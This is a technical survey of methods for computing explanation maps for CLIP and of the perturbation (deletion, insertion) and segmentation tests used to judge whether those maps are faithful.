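# Measuring the faithfulness of CLIP explanation maps with perturbation and segmentation tests

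## What a CLIP explanation map claims and what would make it faithful

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single score for how well they match. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and people use it to classify and search images and as a part of larger systems. CLIP doesn't explain its scores, so researchers compute explanation maps, which are grids of numbers over the image, one per patch or pixel. Each number is meant to give that region's contribution to the score for a given text. Drawn in colour, a map looks like a direct view of what the model used, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers test its accuracy mainly by altering the image and observing how CLIP's output changes, and by comparing the map with hand-drawn outlines of objects.

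### From an image and a text to one score

CLIP consists of two encoders. One turns the image into a vector v, the other turns the text into a vector t of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(image, text) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Training raised the cosine similarity of each true pair and lowered that of every mismatched pair in the batch. This objective has no term for objects or their locations. Each caption is paired with the whole image, so the encoders can use anything in the image that helps distinguish its caption from the other 32,767.

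To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes each class name into a prompt such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the prompts, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on labelled examples of those classes. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. To get probabilities, one multiplies the cosines by a learned scale and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If hiding part of a photograph lowers every class's score by the same amount, the score for "dog" falls but its probability doesn't change. A region can therefore affect a class's score and its probability differently.

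The CLIP versions that researchers most often explain use a vision transformer as the image encoder, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. An image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if they are 16 pixels wide but only 49 if they are 32 pixels wide, which limits how fine a patch-level map can be. Each patch becomes a vector, or token, with information about its position added. An additional class token starts out the same for every image. In each layer (there are 12 in the Base size), attention heads compute weighted sums over all the tokens for each token, and the layer adds the results to that token. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the encoder projects the class token into the space it shares with the text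 and discards the other tokens.

The final patch tokens therefore do not enter the score, as *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Patches affect the score through the class token, which gathers information from them in every layer. By the last layer of a Base model, the patch tokens it gathers from have been through eleven layers of mixing, so a token that started on one object may carry a good deal of information from its neighbours. A map built position by position from internal values relies on each grid position still corresponding to a place in the picture. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) provides some evidence that this roughly holds. It splits the image vector into a sum of contributions from patch positions, and the resulting maps segmented objects better than earlier zero-shot methods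 based on CLIP. But the sum includes only what attention adds directly to the final vector, not effects that pass through later layers.

Other CLIP models use a convolutional encoder, a modified ResNet whose last layer uses attention to pool the image positions into one vector.

### What the map asserts

One photograph that Zhao and colleagues use shows a dog with a frisbee. Anyone who presents an explanation map for this photograph and the text "A dog is playing with frisbee" is claiming that some regions of the image raised the score for that text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant to the decision, and they point out that such claims can be tested.

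A CLIP explanation map explains the score for a particular image and text, so it should change when the text changes. If the text for the same photograph changes from "a dog" to "a frisbee", CLIP computes a different score from a different text vector, and the map should shift to whatever raised that score, presumably from the animal to the disc. Raw attention, which plots the class token's attention weights in the last layer, and Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, never use the text, so they always produce the same map for "dog", "frisbee" and "bicycle".

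Zhao and colleagues' gradient-based method, Grad-ECLIP, produces maps that change with the text. In an image of a person in the snow, "holding" gave high values around the hands, while "standing" gave high values on the legs and on some upright sticks in the background. In a picture of three toys, "toy" highlighted all three, and adding a colour singled out one. With "young horse", the young horse's values increased, while the other horses' values stayed high.

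On the frisbee photograph there is a further twist. Zhao and colleagues applied Grad-ECLIP to CLIP and to BLIP, another vision-language model, with the same sentence, and the map for CLIP put more weight on the frisbee while the map for BLIP put more on the dog. If both maps are right, two models can match the same sentence to the same picture on different grounds, and no amount of staring at the photograph will reveal which grounds belong to which model. (If they are wrong, the difference may lie in how the method fits each architecture.)

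The claim that a region raised the score for a text is also weaker than it sounds, because the region may have raised the score for another text by more. In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped the patches of each image into eight regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time, and selected the region whose blocking lowered the target object's score most. They then kept the cases where at least half of the region's patch centres lay inside the target's bounding boxes and where the target's score fell by more than the other classes' scores did on average. In about 64% of those cases on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 41–42% on the smaller VOC set, the same blocking lowered some other class's score by more than the target's.

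The presence of a second object in the region explains few of these failures, since 39.69–63.64% still failed after Liu and colleagues excluded every class annotated in the image. The exact rates deserve some caution because the target class is more likely to be beaten by one of COCO's 79 rival classes than by one of VOC's 19. Many of the failures are also small. Counting only those where the rival's logit (its input to the softmax) fell by at least 0.5 more than the target's leaves about 36% on COCO and 12–14% on VOC. Still, a region can raise the score for "dog" while raising the score for "sheep" even more, in which case hiding it would increase the probability of "dog" relative to "sheep", so a map for one text does not show why CLIP preferred that text to another.

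### One picture, three questions

A bright patch on the frisbee seems to show that the frisbee influenced the score, but also where the frisbee is. Faithfulness concerns the influence, and is how well the map's values match the real influence of the regions on the model's output. Localisation is how well the map's high values fall on the named object, whatever the model used. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with human expectation. A viewer will probably find this map plausible, because a person would also look at the frisbee.

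Suppose CLIP's score for "a frisbee" came largely from the lawn, because captions about frisbees tend to accompany pictures of lawns. A faithful map would then mark the grass, even though it would localise the frisbee badly and look broken to most people. A map that marked only the frisbee would localise it perfectly and look convincing, but it would misrepresent what produced the score.

Background evidently affected CLIP's scores on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the attention heads they had associated with that cue, accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 48% to 73%. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which studies how far CLIP relies on the object named in the text, likewise treats the object's presence as only one of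 many factors behind a high score.

Localisation and plausibility are more closely related. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation features, defines plausibility as alignment with a human explanation and suggests measuring it by how much a heat map overlaps with bounding boxes, segmentation masks or human attention maps. Localisation and plausibility nearly coincide for a noun like "frisbee", because people expect the map to highlight the object. They differ for "playing" because there is no object to outline, though people still have a view about which parts of the image show it.

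The best recent example of localisation improving without a clear gain in faithfulness comes from outside CLIP. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) trained a convolutional network to sort brain scans into three tumour types, with and without an extra training term that rewards maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the term, the map's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of images instead of 27.24%, and the share of the map's total value inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Tests that altered the scan gave mixed results. With the term, restoring pixels in the map's order gave a better score (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better), removing them gave a worse one (0.41 against 0.36, lower being better), and removing whole regions gave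 the same score of 0.57.

Those last differences are about the size of the spread across the five data splits, so they may be noise. The extra term also changed the model as well as the map, so the comparison is between explanations of two different networks. Still, localisation clearly improved without a matching gain in the perturbation tests.

### Faithfulness as an ordering and as a magnitude

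Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, spell out what a faithful map would have to get right. Write M(A) for the map's value on a region A and E(A) for the effect of that region on the model's output. The ordering claim is that a higher value goes with a larger effect:

if M(A) > M(B), then E(A) > E(B).

The magnitude claim is that a larger difference in value goes with a larger difference in effect:

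if M(A) − M(B) > M(C) − M(D) ≥ 0, then E(A) − E(B) > E(C) − E(D).

Invented numbers for the frisbee photograph show how a map can satisfy the first and fail the second. If the map gives the frisbee 0.9, the dog's head 0.4 and the lawn 0.1, and hiding them lowers the score by 0.050, 0.046 and 0.002, then the map has the order right. But it puts a larger gap between the frisbee and the dog's head, whose effects differ by 0.004, than between the dog's head and the lawn, whose effects differ by 0.044. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the frisbee affected the score much more than the dog's head did.

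A colour scale displays magnitudes, whether or not anyone has checked them. Squaring every value in a map with no negative values preserves their order but makes the map look far more concentrated, and a test that uses only the order will give both versions the same result. Wu and colleagues designed their measure, SaCo, to account for the size of the differences between values as well as their order. Some maps also leave out negative effects. Grad-ECLIP sets negative values to zero, so a region that lowered the score looks the same as one that had no effect.

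Neither claim is likely to hold for every pair of regions in every image. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and so must lose information, which makes any method too easy to refute with a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or kind of input. This seems to be the only workable approach for CLIP, where a method might do well on "a frisbee" and badly on "playing".

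### Why there is no answer key

None of this is simple to check, because nobody can list the true effects E(A). Wu and colleagues note that this field has no justified ground truth. Asking people does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Zhao and colleagues ran a user study in which 34 participants guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6% without maps and 80.0% with them. Helping people predict CLIP's scores is a sensible goal for a map, but the round with maps always came second, so some of the gain may have come from practice and from seeing more examples of CLIP's scores. Even a gain caused by the maps would not show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words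 when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system even though its highlights would all be false explanations of the model's decisions.

A deeper difficulty is that a patch may have no single true effect. Giving each patch one number assumes that the patches contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heat maps in general, without endorsing it. It is doubtful in a transformer, where every token can draw on every other. If either half of the frisbee is hidden alone, the other half may be enough to keep the score up, but if both are hidden, the score may drop sharply. How much each half matters therefore depends on what else is visible, and 196 patches allow about 10⁵⁹ combinations of visible and hidden. It is also not obvious what "hidden" should mean. Wu and colleagues replace pixels with the image's mean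 value, whereas Liu and colleagues leave the pixels alone and block attention to the patches. These interventions can give different effects for the same region.

Every test therefore uses a substitute for the missing ground truth. Perturbation tests hide or restore regions in order of their map values, run CLIP again at each step, and record how its output changes. These tests at least measure the model's own responses, though Wu and colleagues call pixel replacement a proxy, and Akter and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the fill, the shape of the regions and the order of removal.

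Segmentation tests compare the map with an object mask, an outline that a person has drawn around the named object. The mask does not depend on the model, so the frisbee's outline is the same for CLIP and BLIP. Zhao and colleagues report such tests as a measure of localisation "rather than a faithfulness metric". Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human labels out of faithfulness testing altogether because, they argue, these labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

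## How the compared maps are computed

Every method compared on CLIP assigns a number to each of an image's N patches, M₁ to M_N, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. The methods differ in which of the network's internal quantities they use to compute these numbers. Most use gradients. The gradient of the score S with respect to an internal value is the rate at which S changes when that value changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the network's internal values.

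### Grad-CAM on a transformer

Grad-CAM (2017) comes from work on convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of grids called channels. It weights each channel by its gradient and adds the channels up. A transformer layer has no such grids, but each of its tokens is a vector of d numbers, and researchers treat the d dimensions as the channels. For a layer with class token z₀ and patch tokens z₁ to z_N, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, define the map as

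w_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∂S/∂z_i[k]

M_i = max(0, (1/d) Σ_k w_k z_i[k])

The weight w_k is the gradient for dimension k, averaged over the tokens. M_i is the sum of the components of patch i's token, each multiplied by its weight w_k, with negative sums set to zero.

Averaging gives every position the same weights. That suits a convolutional classifier that averages over positions before classifying the image, but CLIP's class token attends to some patches far more than to others. A patch whose token has the right content can get a high value in the map even if the class token barely attends to it. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues saw Grad-CAM highlight points unrelated to the text. They concluded that the layer features of a vision transformer don't suit this family of methods.

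Grad-CAM also requires choosing a layer. The last layer can't be used because the final patch tokens don't enter the score and so have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the penultimate layer. Bousselham and colleagues tried several layers and got the best results from layer 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16. They also included the class token's gradient in the average because this worked slightly better than leaving it out. Such tuning favors the baseline, but it means that the rows labelled "Grad-CAM" in the two papers describe maps from different layers of the network.

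### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a fixed amount of "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapted it to transformers. They give the target class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0. On CLIP, the score for the text takes the place of the target class. If input x_j reaches output i of a linear layer through the weight w_ji, its relevance is

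R_j = Σ_i [ x_j w_ji / Σ_j′ x_j′ w_j′i ] R_i

where both sums include only the products that aren't negative. Each output thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to it. The shares add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

The basic rule works poorly in two parts of a transformer. The first is the skip connection, where a layer adds its result to its input token. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and the rule splits an output relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. The total is still 1, but values this large soon dwarf all the others. The second is the matrix multiplication inside attention, where the rule doesn't conserve relevance at all. In both cases, Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance so that each branch's share is proportional to the absolute value of its total. In the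 example, the branches get 100/199 and 99/199, or about 0.503 and 0.497. This keeps the numbers stable, but the branch that lowered the output now has positive relevance.

The method then combines relevance with gradients at the attention maps. Let A_l be the attention map of layer l, whose entry in row i and column j is the attention that token i pays to token j. Let R_l be the relevance of those entries and ∇A_l the gradient of the score with respect to them. Then

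Ā_l = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A_l ⊙ R_l)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. The product of the Ā_l, from the last layer to the first, adds up all the chains of attention by which a patch could have reached the class token. The class token's row of that product is the map. Rollout has the same structure but puts plain attention where this method has gradient times relevance, which is why it can't respond to the text.

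Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the relevance rules. They weight the attention itself by its gradient,

Ā_l = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A_l ⊙ A_l)

and update a matrix R, which starts as the identity, once per layer from the first to the last:

R ← R + Ā_l R

The update amounts to multiplying R by I + Ā_l, so the only real change from the 2020 method is that A_l replaces R_l. This version needs only the attention maps and their gradients, which makes it much easier to apply to a new model. The paper also gives rules for networks in which image and text tokens attend to each other, but these don't apply to CLIP, which processes images and text in separate encoders.

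Because A_l is a factor, a patch can't score highly along a chain that gives it almost no attention. Zhao and colleagues found CLIP's attention extremely sparse and blamed this for the confusing maps they got from the 2021 method. Bousselham and colleagues saw a few very bright pixels in raw attention maps, often in the background, and similar artefacts in the 2021 method's maps.

### One method, several names

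The 2021 method is called GAE or GAME, after its paper's title, and Transformer-MM, after its code repository. Bousselham and colleagues call it CheferCAM. The labels can also leave it unclear which method produced a score. Gandelsman and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for one row of their segmentation table, but the segmentation table in *LeGrad* lists the same three scores, to two decimals, under CheferCAM. Two different methods are unlikely to match that closely, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

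The Grad-CAM rows in those two tables are also identical, and they probably don't come from the token formula above. Gandelsman and colleagues refer readers to the 2020 paper for details of the methods they compared. According to Chefer and colleagues, the Grad-CAM in that paper works on the last layer's attention map, so it weights attention heads instead of token dimensions. Bousselham and colleagues list a map that closely fits this description separately, as AttentionCAM. It multiplies each head's attention map in the last layer by the head's average gradient, adds the results, and takes the class token's row.

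### A correction for position

The relevance rules had a leak, which Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, set out to fix. The token that enters the first layer is a sum, z_i = e_i + p_i, in which e_i comes from the patch's pixels and p_i encodes its position. Earlier rules credited only e_i, so the relevance that arrived at the input fell short of what had left the output. The correction gives the position vector its own share, dimension by dimension:

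R(p_i) = p_i · R(z_i) / (p_i + e_i + ε)

Here ε is a small constant for numerical stability. The patch's final value adds together the positive relevance of both parts.

Bakish and colleagues built their rules on AttnLRP, a newer set of relevance rules than Chefer's, and ran their image tests on DeiT, an image classifier, rather than CLIP. CLIP's vision transformer also adds position vectors at the input, so the argument about conservation should apply to it too. It is less clear what the extra relevance means for an image. The vector p_i is the same for every image, and masking a patch changes only e_i, so a patch can receive relevance for its position that masking its pixels would not remove.

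### Head decomposition

A transformer layer adds its results to each token and never overwrites it, so the final class token is a running total. Gandelsman and colleagues use this to take the image vector v apart. Let a_l be what attention adds to the class token in layer l, and m_l what the layer's small token-by-token network, its multilayer perceptron or MLP, adds. If z₀ is the class token before the first layer and J is the projection into the space shared with text, then

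v = J z₀ + Σ_l J a_l + Σ_l J m_l

Attention's addition is itself a sum. In layer l, head h gives token i an attention weight α and passes the token's content through a matrix W:

a_l = Σ_h Σ_i α_(l,h,i) W_(l,h) z_i

where z_i is the token as it enters the layer. Every term now belongs to one position, one layer and one head:

c_(i,l,h) = J α_(l,h,i) W_(l,h) z_i

These terms lie in the same space as the text vector t, so the dot product of a term with t measures how much that term wrote in the text's direction. Adding up all the layers and heads for one position gives the map:

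M_i = t · Σ_l Σ_h c_(i,l,h)

The encoder complicates this by normalising the class token just before projecting it. Gandelsman and colleagues measure the scaling factor on the image being explained, include it in J, and divide the leftover constant equally among the terms. The terms still add up correctly for that image, but hiding part of it would change the scaling factor.

The segmentation test also subtracts the average of the maps for all 1,000 ImageNet class descriptions. Because the formula is linear in the text vector t, this is the same as replacing t with t minus the average class vector. The resulting map shows which areas of the image favoured "dog" over the average class, which is somewhat different from showing which areas raised the score for "dog". It is arguably more useful for explaining a classification, which depends only on differences between scores. Two descriptions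 are compared in the same way, by subtracting one map from the other to show which areas favoured which description.

#### What the sum leaves out

The map keeps only the attention terms at patch positions. To see how much the other terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, which removes information about the particular image, and measured zero-shot accuracy. The models were OpenCLIP versions trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs. Averaging out all the MLP terms lowered accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% for ViT-B-16, from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L-14, and from 77.95% to 76.30% for ViT-H-14. Averaging out the attention terms in all but the last four layers made little difference, but averaging out those four as well cut accuracy drastically. The map also omits the term from the class token's attention to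 itself, which doesn't correspond to any image patch. Removing that term lowered ViT-B-16's accuracy from 70.22% to 69.37%.

The ablations measure only direct effects, meaning what a component adds straight to the final image vector. When an MLP's term in the final sum was replaced with an average, later layers still received the MLP's real output. So the ablations support leaving the MLPs and early layers out of the sum, at least for classification, but they don't show that those parts are unimportant. The early layers help determine what the tokens contain when they reach the last four layers. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a text's score can change considerably without changing which class ranks first.

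#### TextSpan

Several later tables, including *LeGrad*'s, label this map "TextSpan". In the original paper, TextSpan is a different procedure that labels attention heads with text and produces no map. It starts with one head's outputs over many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them general image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. It finds the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the outputs, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats. It labels one head in ViT-L with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another with a list of places.

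With 60 sentences per head in the last four layers and everything else replaced by averages, ViT-L had an accuracy of 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Some heads didn't get a coherent label, but the map doesn't depend on the labels. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) uses the name in its original sense.

#### Deleting components one by one

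A test on CLIP suggests that projecting a component onto the text does not fully measure its contribution. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's final class token as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary had 30,000 directions, of which at most 64 were active for any image. They ranked the active directions by estimated importance for a class name, set them to zero starting with the most important, and measured how the output of CLIP ViT-L/14 changed on 5,000 ImageNet images. They also started with all directions at zero and restored them in order.

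The Logit Lens ranking used only each direction's alignment with the text. Another ranking multiplied that alignment by the direction's activation, which measures how strongly the direction was present in the image. Dreyer and colleagues proposed multiplying the activation by the gradient instead, and they report that this ranking gave the steepest fall in the deletion test and the fastest recovery in the insertion test. Multiplying Logit Lens by the activation improved its deletion results, but it still did worse than the gradient version, especially when only a few interdependent directions were involved.

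Their algebra shows where the difference comes from. Write u_j for direction j after projection into the shared space and a_j for its activation. If one neglects a small bias, activation times gradient is proportional to

a_j [ cos(u_j, t) − S · cos(u_j, v) ]

Logit Lens uses only the first cosine. The other term arises because CLIP's score is a cosine, which divides by the length of the image vector. If u_j points along v, then cos(u_j, v) is 1 and cos(u_j, t) equals S, so the bracket is zero. It should be zero, because lengthening v without turning it doesn't change its angle to t.

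Head decomposition also scores its terms by projecting them onto the text, so it omits the same correction. The omission is probably smaller once the average class map is subtracted, because the correction then scales with the gap between the text's score and the average score rather than with the text's score itself. Dreyer and colleagues studied the final class token, which has no positions, so their result applies to how to weight a contribution, not to where in the image it came from.

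Bu and Gandelsman ran a deletion test on the CLIP models with a convolutional encoder. In these models, only the final attention pooling can be decomposed into heads and positions. Every earlier block ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so its output is no longer a plain sum of earlier contributions. They split the image vector further into pairs, each combining one channel of the last convolutional block, which they call a "neuron", with one pooling head. Replacing a fixed 80% of the pairs with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy by only about 5%, so a small set of pairs, the same for every image, evidently accounts for most of the model's classification accuracy.

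### The other maps in the same tables

LeGrad, the method that gives Bousselham and colleagues' paper its name, keeps the gradient of the attention map and drops the attention:

M_i = (1/L) Σ_l mean over heads and rows r of max(0, ∂s_l/∂A_l[r, i])

where L is the number of layers and s_l is a score that the method obtains by comparing the tokens of layer l with the text. CLIP itself never outputs these intermediate scores, so LeGrad partly explains predictions that the model would have made if it had stopped early. Leaving out the attention also changes the question. The gradient with respect to an attention weight shows how much the score would rise if a token attended more to patch i, and it can be large for a patch that CLIP in fact ignored. The benefit is that a background patch which soaks up attention for every text has little gradient and fades from the map. LeGrad is also quick, at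 96 images per second on ViT-B/16 in Bousselham and colleagues' timing, against 21 for the 2021 Chefer method and 3.8 for head decomposition.

Grad-ECLIP looks at the last attention layer. Let o be that layer's attention output for the class token and u_i the value vector of patch i, which is the content that attention passes on. Zhao and colleagues approximate the score as a weighted sum of the channels of o, with the gradients as weights, and divide it among the patches:

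M_i = max(0, λ_i Σ_c (∂S/∂o[c]) u_i[c])

If λ_i were the real attention weight, this would be close to head decomposition for a single layer, apart from the clipping. Zhao and colleagues found those weights too sparse, so they instead use the query-key products that go into the softmax, rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

Loosening the attention weights can change which patch scores highest. Suppose three patches have attention inputs of 8, 5 and 2. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, while the loosened weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the second patch's content matches the text three times as well as the first's, the softmax weights give the first patch a relative score of 0.95 and the second 0.14, while the loosened weights give them 1 and 1.5. Loosening can bring out patches that the sparse softmax weights would hide, but the values no longer add up to the attention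 layer's output.

MaskCLIP takes the value vectors of the last attention layer, passes them through the remaining linear layers as if each patch were a class token, and plots their cosine similarity with the text embedding. CLIP Surgery plots a similar measure after altering the network, because in the original CLIP, background patches often match the text better than the object does. Zhao and colleagues object that both methods use only a forward pass, so the features they highlight may not have influenced the score. CLIP Surgery has the further problem that its map describes a modified network.

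M2IB computes its maps by optimisation instead of a fixed formula. It follows the information bottleneck principle, compressing a representation as far as possible while keeping what matters for the task, which here is the match between image and text. The user must choose several settings for the optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues see as a limit on the method's practical use.

### Token positions and input patches

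Grad-CAM, head decomposition, Grad-ECLIP and MaskCLIP all compute their values from tokens in the later layers and display each value over its token's original patch, although by then the token also carries information from other patches. Perturbation tests instead change the pixels, before the model mixes information between patches.

In the photograph of the dog with the frisbee, the token over the dog's head may have picked up information about the disc beside it by layer 11. If the class token gets its "frisbee" information mainly from that token, head decomposition will correctly put a high value on the dog's head. But masking the dog's head may hardly lower the score, because the disc is still in the picture and the token over the masked area can still collect information about it in the early layers. Masking the disc would lower the score much more. The map therefore fails the test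 even though it shows direct effects correctly.

Chefer's methods try to close this gap by multiplying attention through all the layers back to the input. Their accounting is cruder, though, because they discard negative contributions at every layer, and the 2021 method does not separately account for what the MLPs do to the tokens. LeGrad also uses all the layers, but it averages their maps without tracing how content moved between positions. The gap may not matter much for a large object, because most of the mixing could take place among patches of the same object. It is more worrying for small objects and for the bright background points in attention maps, where a high value may have little to do with the pixels at that position.

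### Properties that affect the tests

Clipping, which sets a map's negative values to zero, matters when a test masks patches from the lowest value upwards, because the clipped patches are all tied and the tester has no order in which to mask them. Sparse maps may correctly pick out a few influential patches and still score poorly against an object mask, because they give most of the object low values. Chefer and colleagues noted in 2020 that it isn't clear whether a map should cover all the pixels of the object or mark only the few places that led the model to choose the label. A map that doesn't depend on the text will get the same result whichever class the tester chooses.

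For the methods with a fixed formula, these properties are as follows.

| Map | Negative values | Spread on CLIP | Depends on the text | Effects it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, Rollout | None arise | Sparse | No | Attention weights only |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | Set to zero | Noisy, with stray points | Yes | All paths after the chosen layer, estimated from gradients |
| Chefer 2020 (relevance rules) | Set to zero | Probably sparse, since relevance scales with attention | Yes | Chains of attention through all layers |
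| Chefer 2021 (GAE, GAME, CheferCAM, Transformer-MM) | Set to zero | Sparse | Yes | Chains of attention through all layers |
| Head decomposition ("TextSpan") | Kept | Follows attention, mostly in the last four layers | Yes | Direct effects only |
| LeGrad | Set to zero | Less tied to attention | Yes | Each layer's effect on its own intermediate score |
| Grad-ECLIP | Set to zero | Broad by design | Yes | Last attention layer only |
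| MaskCLIP | Kept | Noisy background | Yes | None; it measures similarity |
| CLIP Surgery | Kept | Broad, nearly even over the object | Yes | None; it measures similarity in an altered network |

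## Running a patch-perturbation test

A perturbation test uses an explanation map to rank the parts of an image by importance. If the ranking is right, hiding the top-ranked parts first should make CLIP's output fall quickly. The tester plots the output against the share of the image hidden and summarizes the result as the area under the curve.

### From pixel flipping to IMD

The idea is older than CLIP. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), it began as "pixel flipping" on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where researchers altered the pixels that a relevance map ranked highest and watched the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues extended it to deep networks in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They perturbed whole regions, starting with the most relevant, and scored each map by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.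 If f₀ is the output for the original image and f_k the output after k of K steps, then

AOPC = (1/(K+1)) Σ_k (f₀ − f_k), for k from 0 to K

and a large value is good.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion in *RISE* (2018). They objected to the usual comparison of maps with regions drawn by people, which takes a lot of work and can't show whether a map gives the true cause of the model's decision. Deletion removes the highest-valued pixels first and measures the area under the class-probability curve. That area is the average of the f_k, so with the same steps and fill, AOPC is f₀ minus the deletion area, and the two always rank maps in the same order for a given model and set of images. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-valued pixels first.

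Papers on transformers mostly follow Chefer and colleagues' 2020 version. Positive perturbation, which is the same as deletion, masks from the highest map value to the lowest, and negative perturbation masks from the lowest to the highest. Bousselham and colleagues give the same definitions in their main text but swap them in their supplement. Their tables make sense only with the main text's definitions.

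| Test | Starts from | Each step | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | Original image | Masks the highest values left | Large area over the curve |
| Deletion, positive perturbation | Original image | Masks the highest values left | Small area under the curve |
| Negative perturbation | Original image | Masks the lowest values left | Large area under the curve |
| Insertion | Empty or blurred image | Restores the highest values still missing | Large area under the curve |
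| IMD | Both | Insertion area minus deletion area | Large difference |

### Choosing the text

The first decision is which text the map should explain. On a classification benchmark, the text can name either the class CLIP predicted or the true class. Both choices give the same map when CLIP classifies an image correctly, so any difference in the test results comes from the images it misclassifies.

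If CLIP labels a photograph of a dog "sheep", a good map for "sheep" marks the regions that caused the error. Positive perturbation masks those regions first, which may make CLIP switch to "dog". Accuracy then rises, which counts against the map even though the map was right. With a good map for "dog", negative perturbation masks everything else first, including the misleading regions, and any resulting correction counts in the map's favour.

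Chefer and colleagues expected class-dependent maps to score better with the true class, and other maps to score about the same either way. They found this pattern on a vision transformer trained as a classifier. With the true class, their 2020 method improved from 54.16 to 55.04 on negative perturbation and from 17.03 to 16.04 on positive perturbation. An older form of relevance propagation, whose maps barely change with the class, scored 43.49 on negative perturbation both times. The identical scores suggest that they measured accuracy against the true label in both versions, since otherwise even an unchanged map would have scored differently.

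The predicted class is the natural choice for explaining CLIP's prediction, and it needs no ground-truth labels. With this choice, it would be more consistent to record how often CLIP keeps its original prediction than how often it is correct. The true class is better for finding which regions support the right answer.

The test can use a caption instead of a class name. Zhao and colleagues computed maps for the captions of COCO photographs, which tests whether a method works on whole sentences. A caption has no fixed list of alternatives, so the tester can't count correct classifications.

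### Ranking and masking

The tester computes the map once, on the unaltered image, and uses it to rank the patches. This ranking stays fixed because the test evaluates the original map, even though CLIP may start to rely on other evidence as the patches it first used are removed.

Ranking whole patches uses all the information in the map, and masking a whole patch removes all the pixels that feed one token. Most published tests rank pixels instead. They enlarge the map by interpolation and mask a fixed share of the pixels at each step, which allows comparison between maps of different resolutions. Zhao and colleagues mask 0.5% of the pixels per step. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is 251 pixels, close to the 256 in a 16 by 16 patch. But interpolated values vary smoothly across patch borders, so the masked pixels will often belong to several neighbouring patches, each of which stays partly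 visible. Masking whole patches shows the effect of each map value more directly, but it produces a coarser curve on models with large patches.

Some tests remove content in other ways. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) describes a test that erases each pixel by covering it with a black square three pixels wide. Chefer and colleagues (2021) removed tokens from the input to models that answer questions about images. Removing tokens avoids having to choose a fill, a choice that can change the result considerably.

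The tester also decides when to stop perturbing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion algorithm sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step until none are left. Chefer and colleagues measured the area under the curve between 10% and 90% of pixels erased, and Bousselham and colleagues between 0% and 90%. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, with half the pixels removed or restored. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) cites studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

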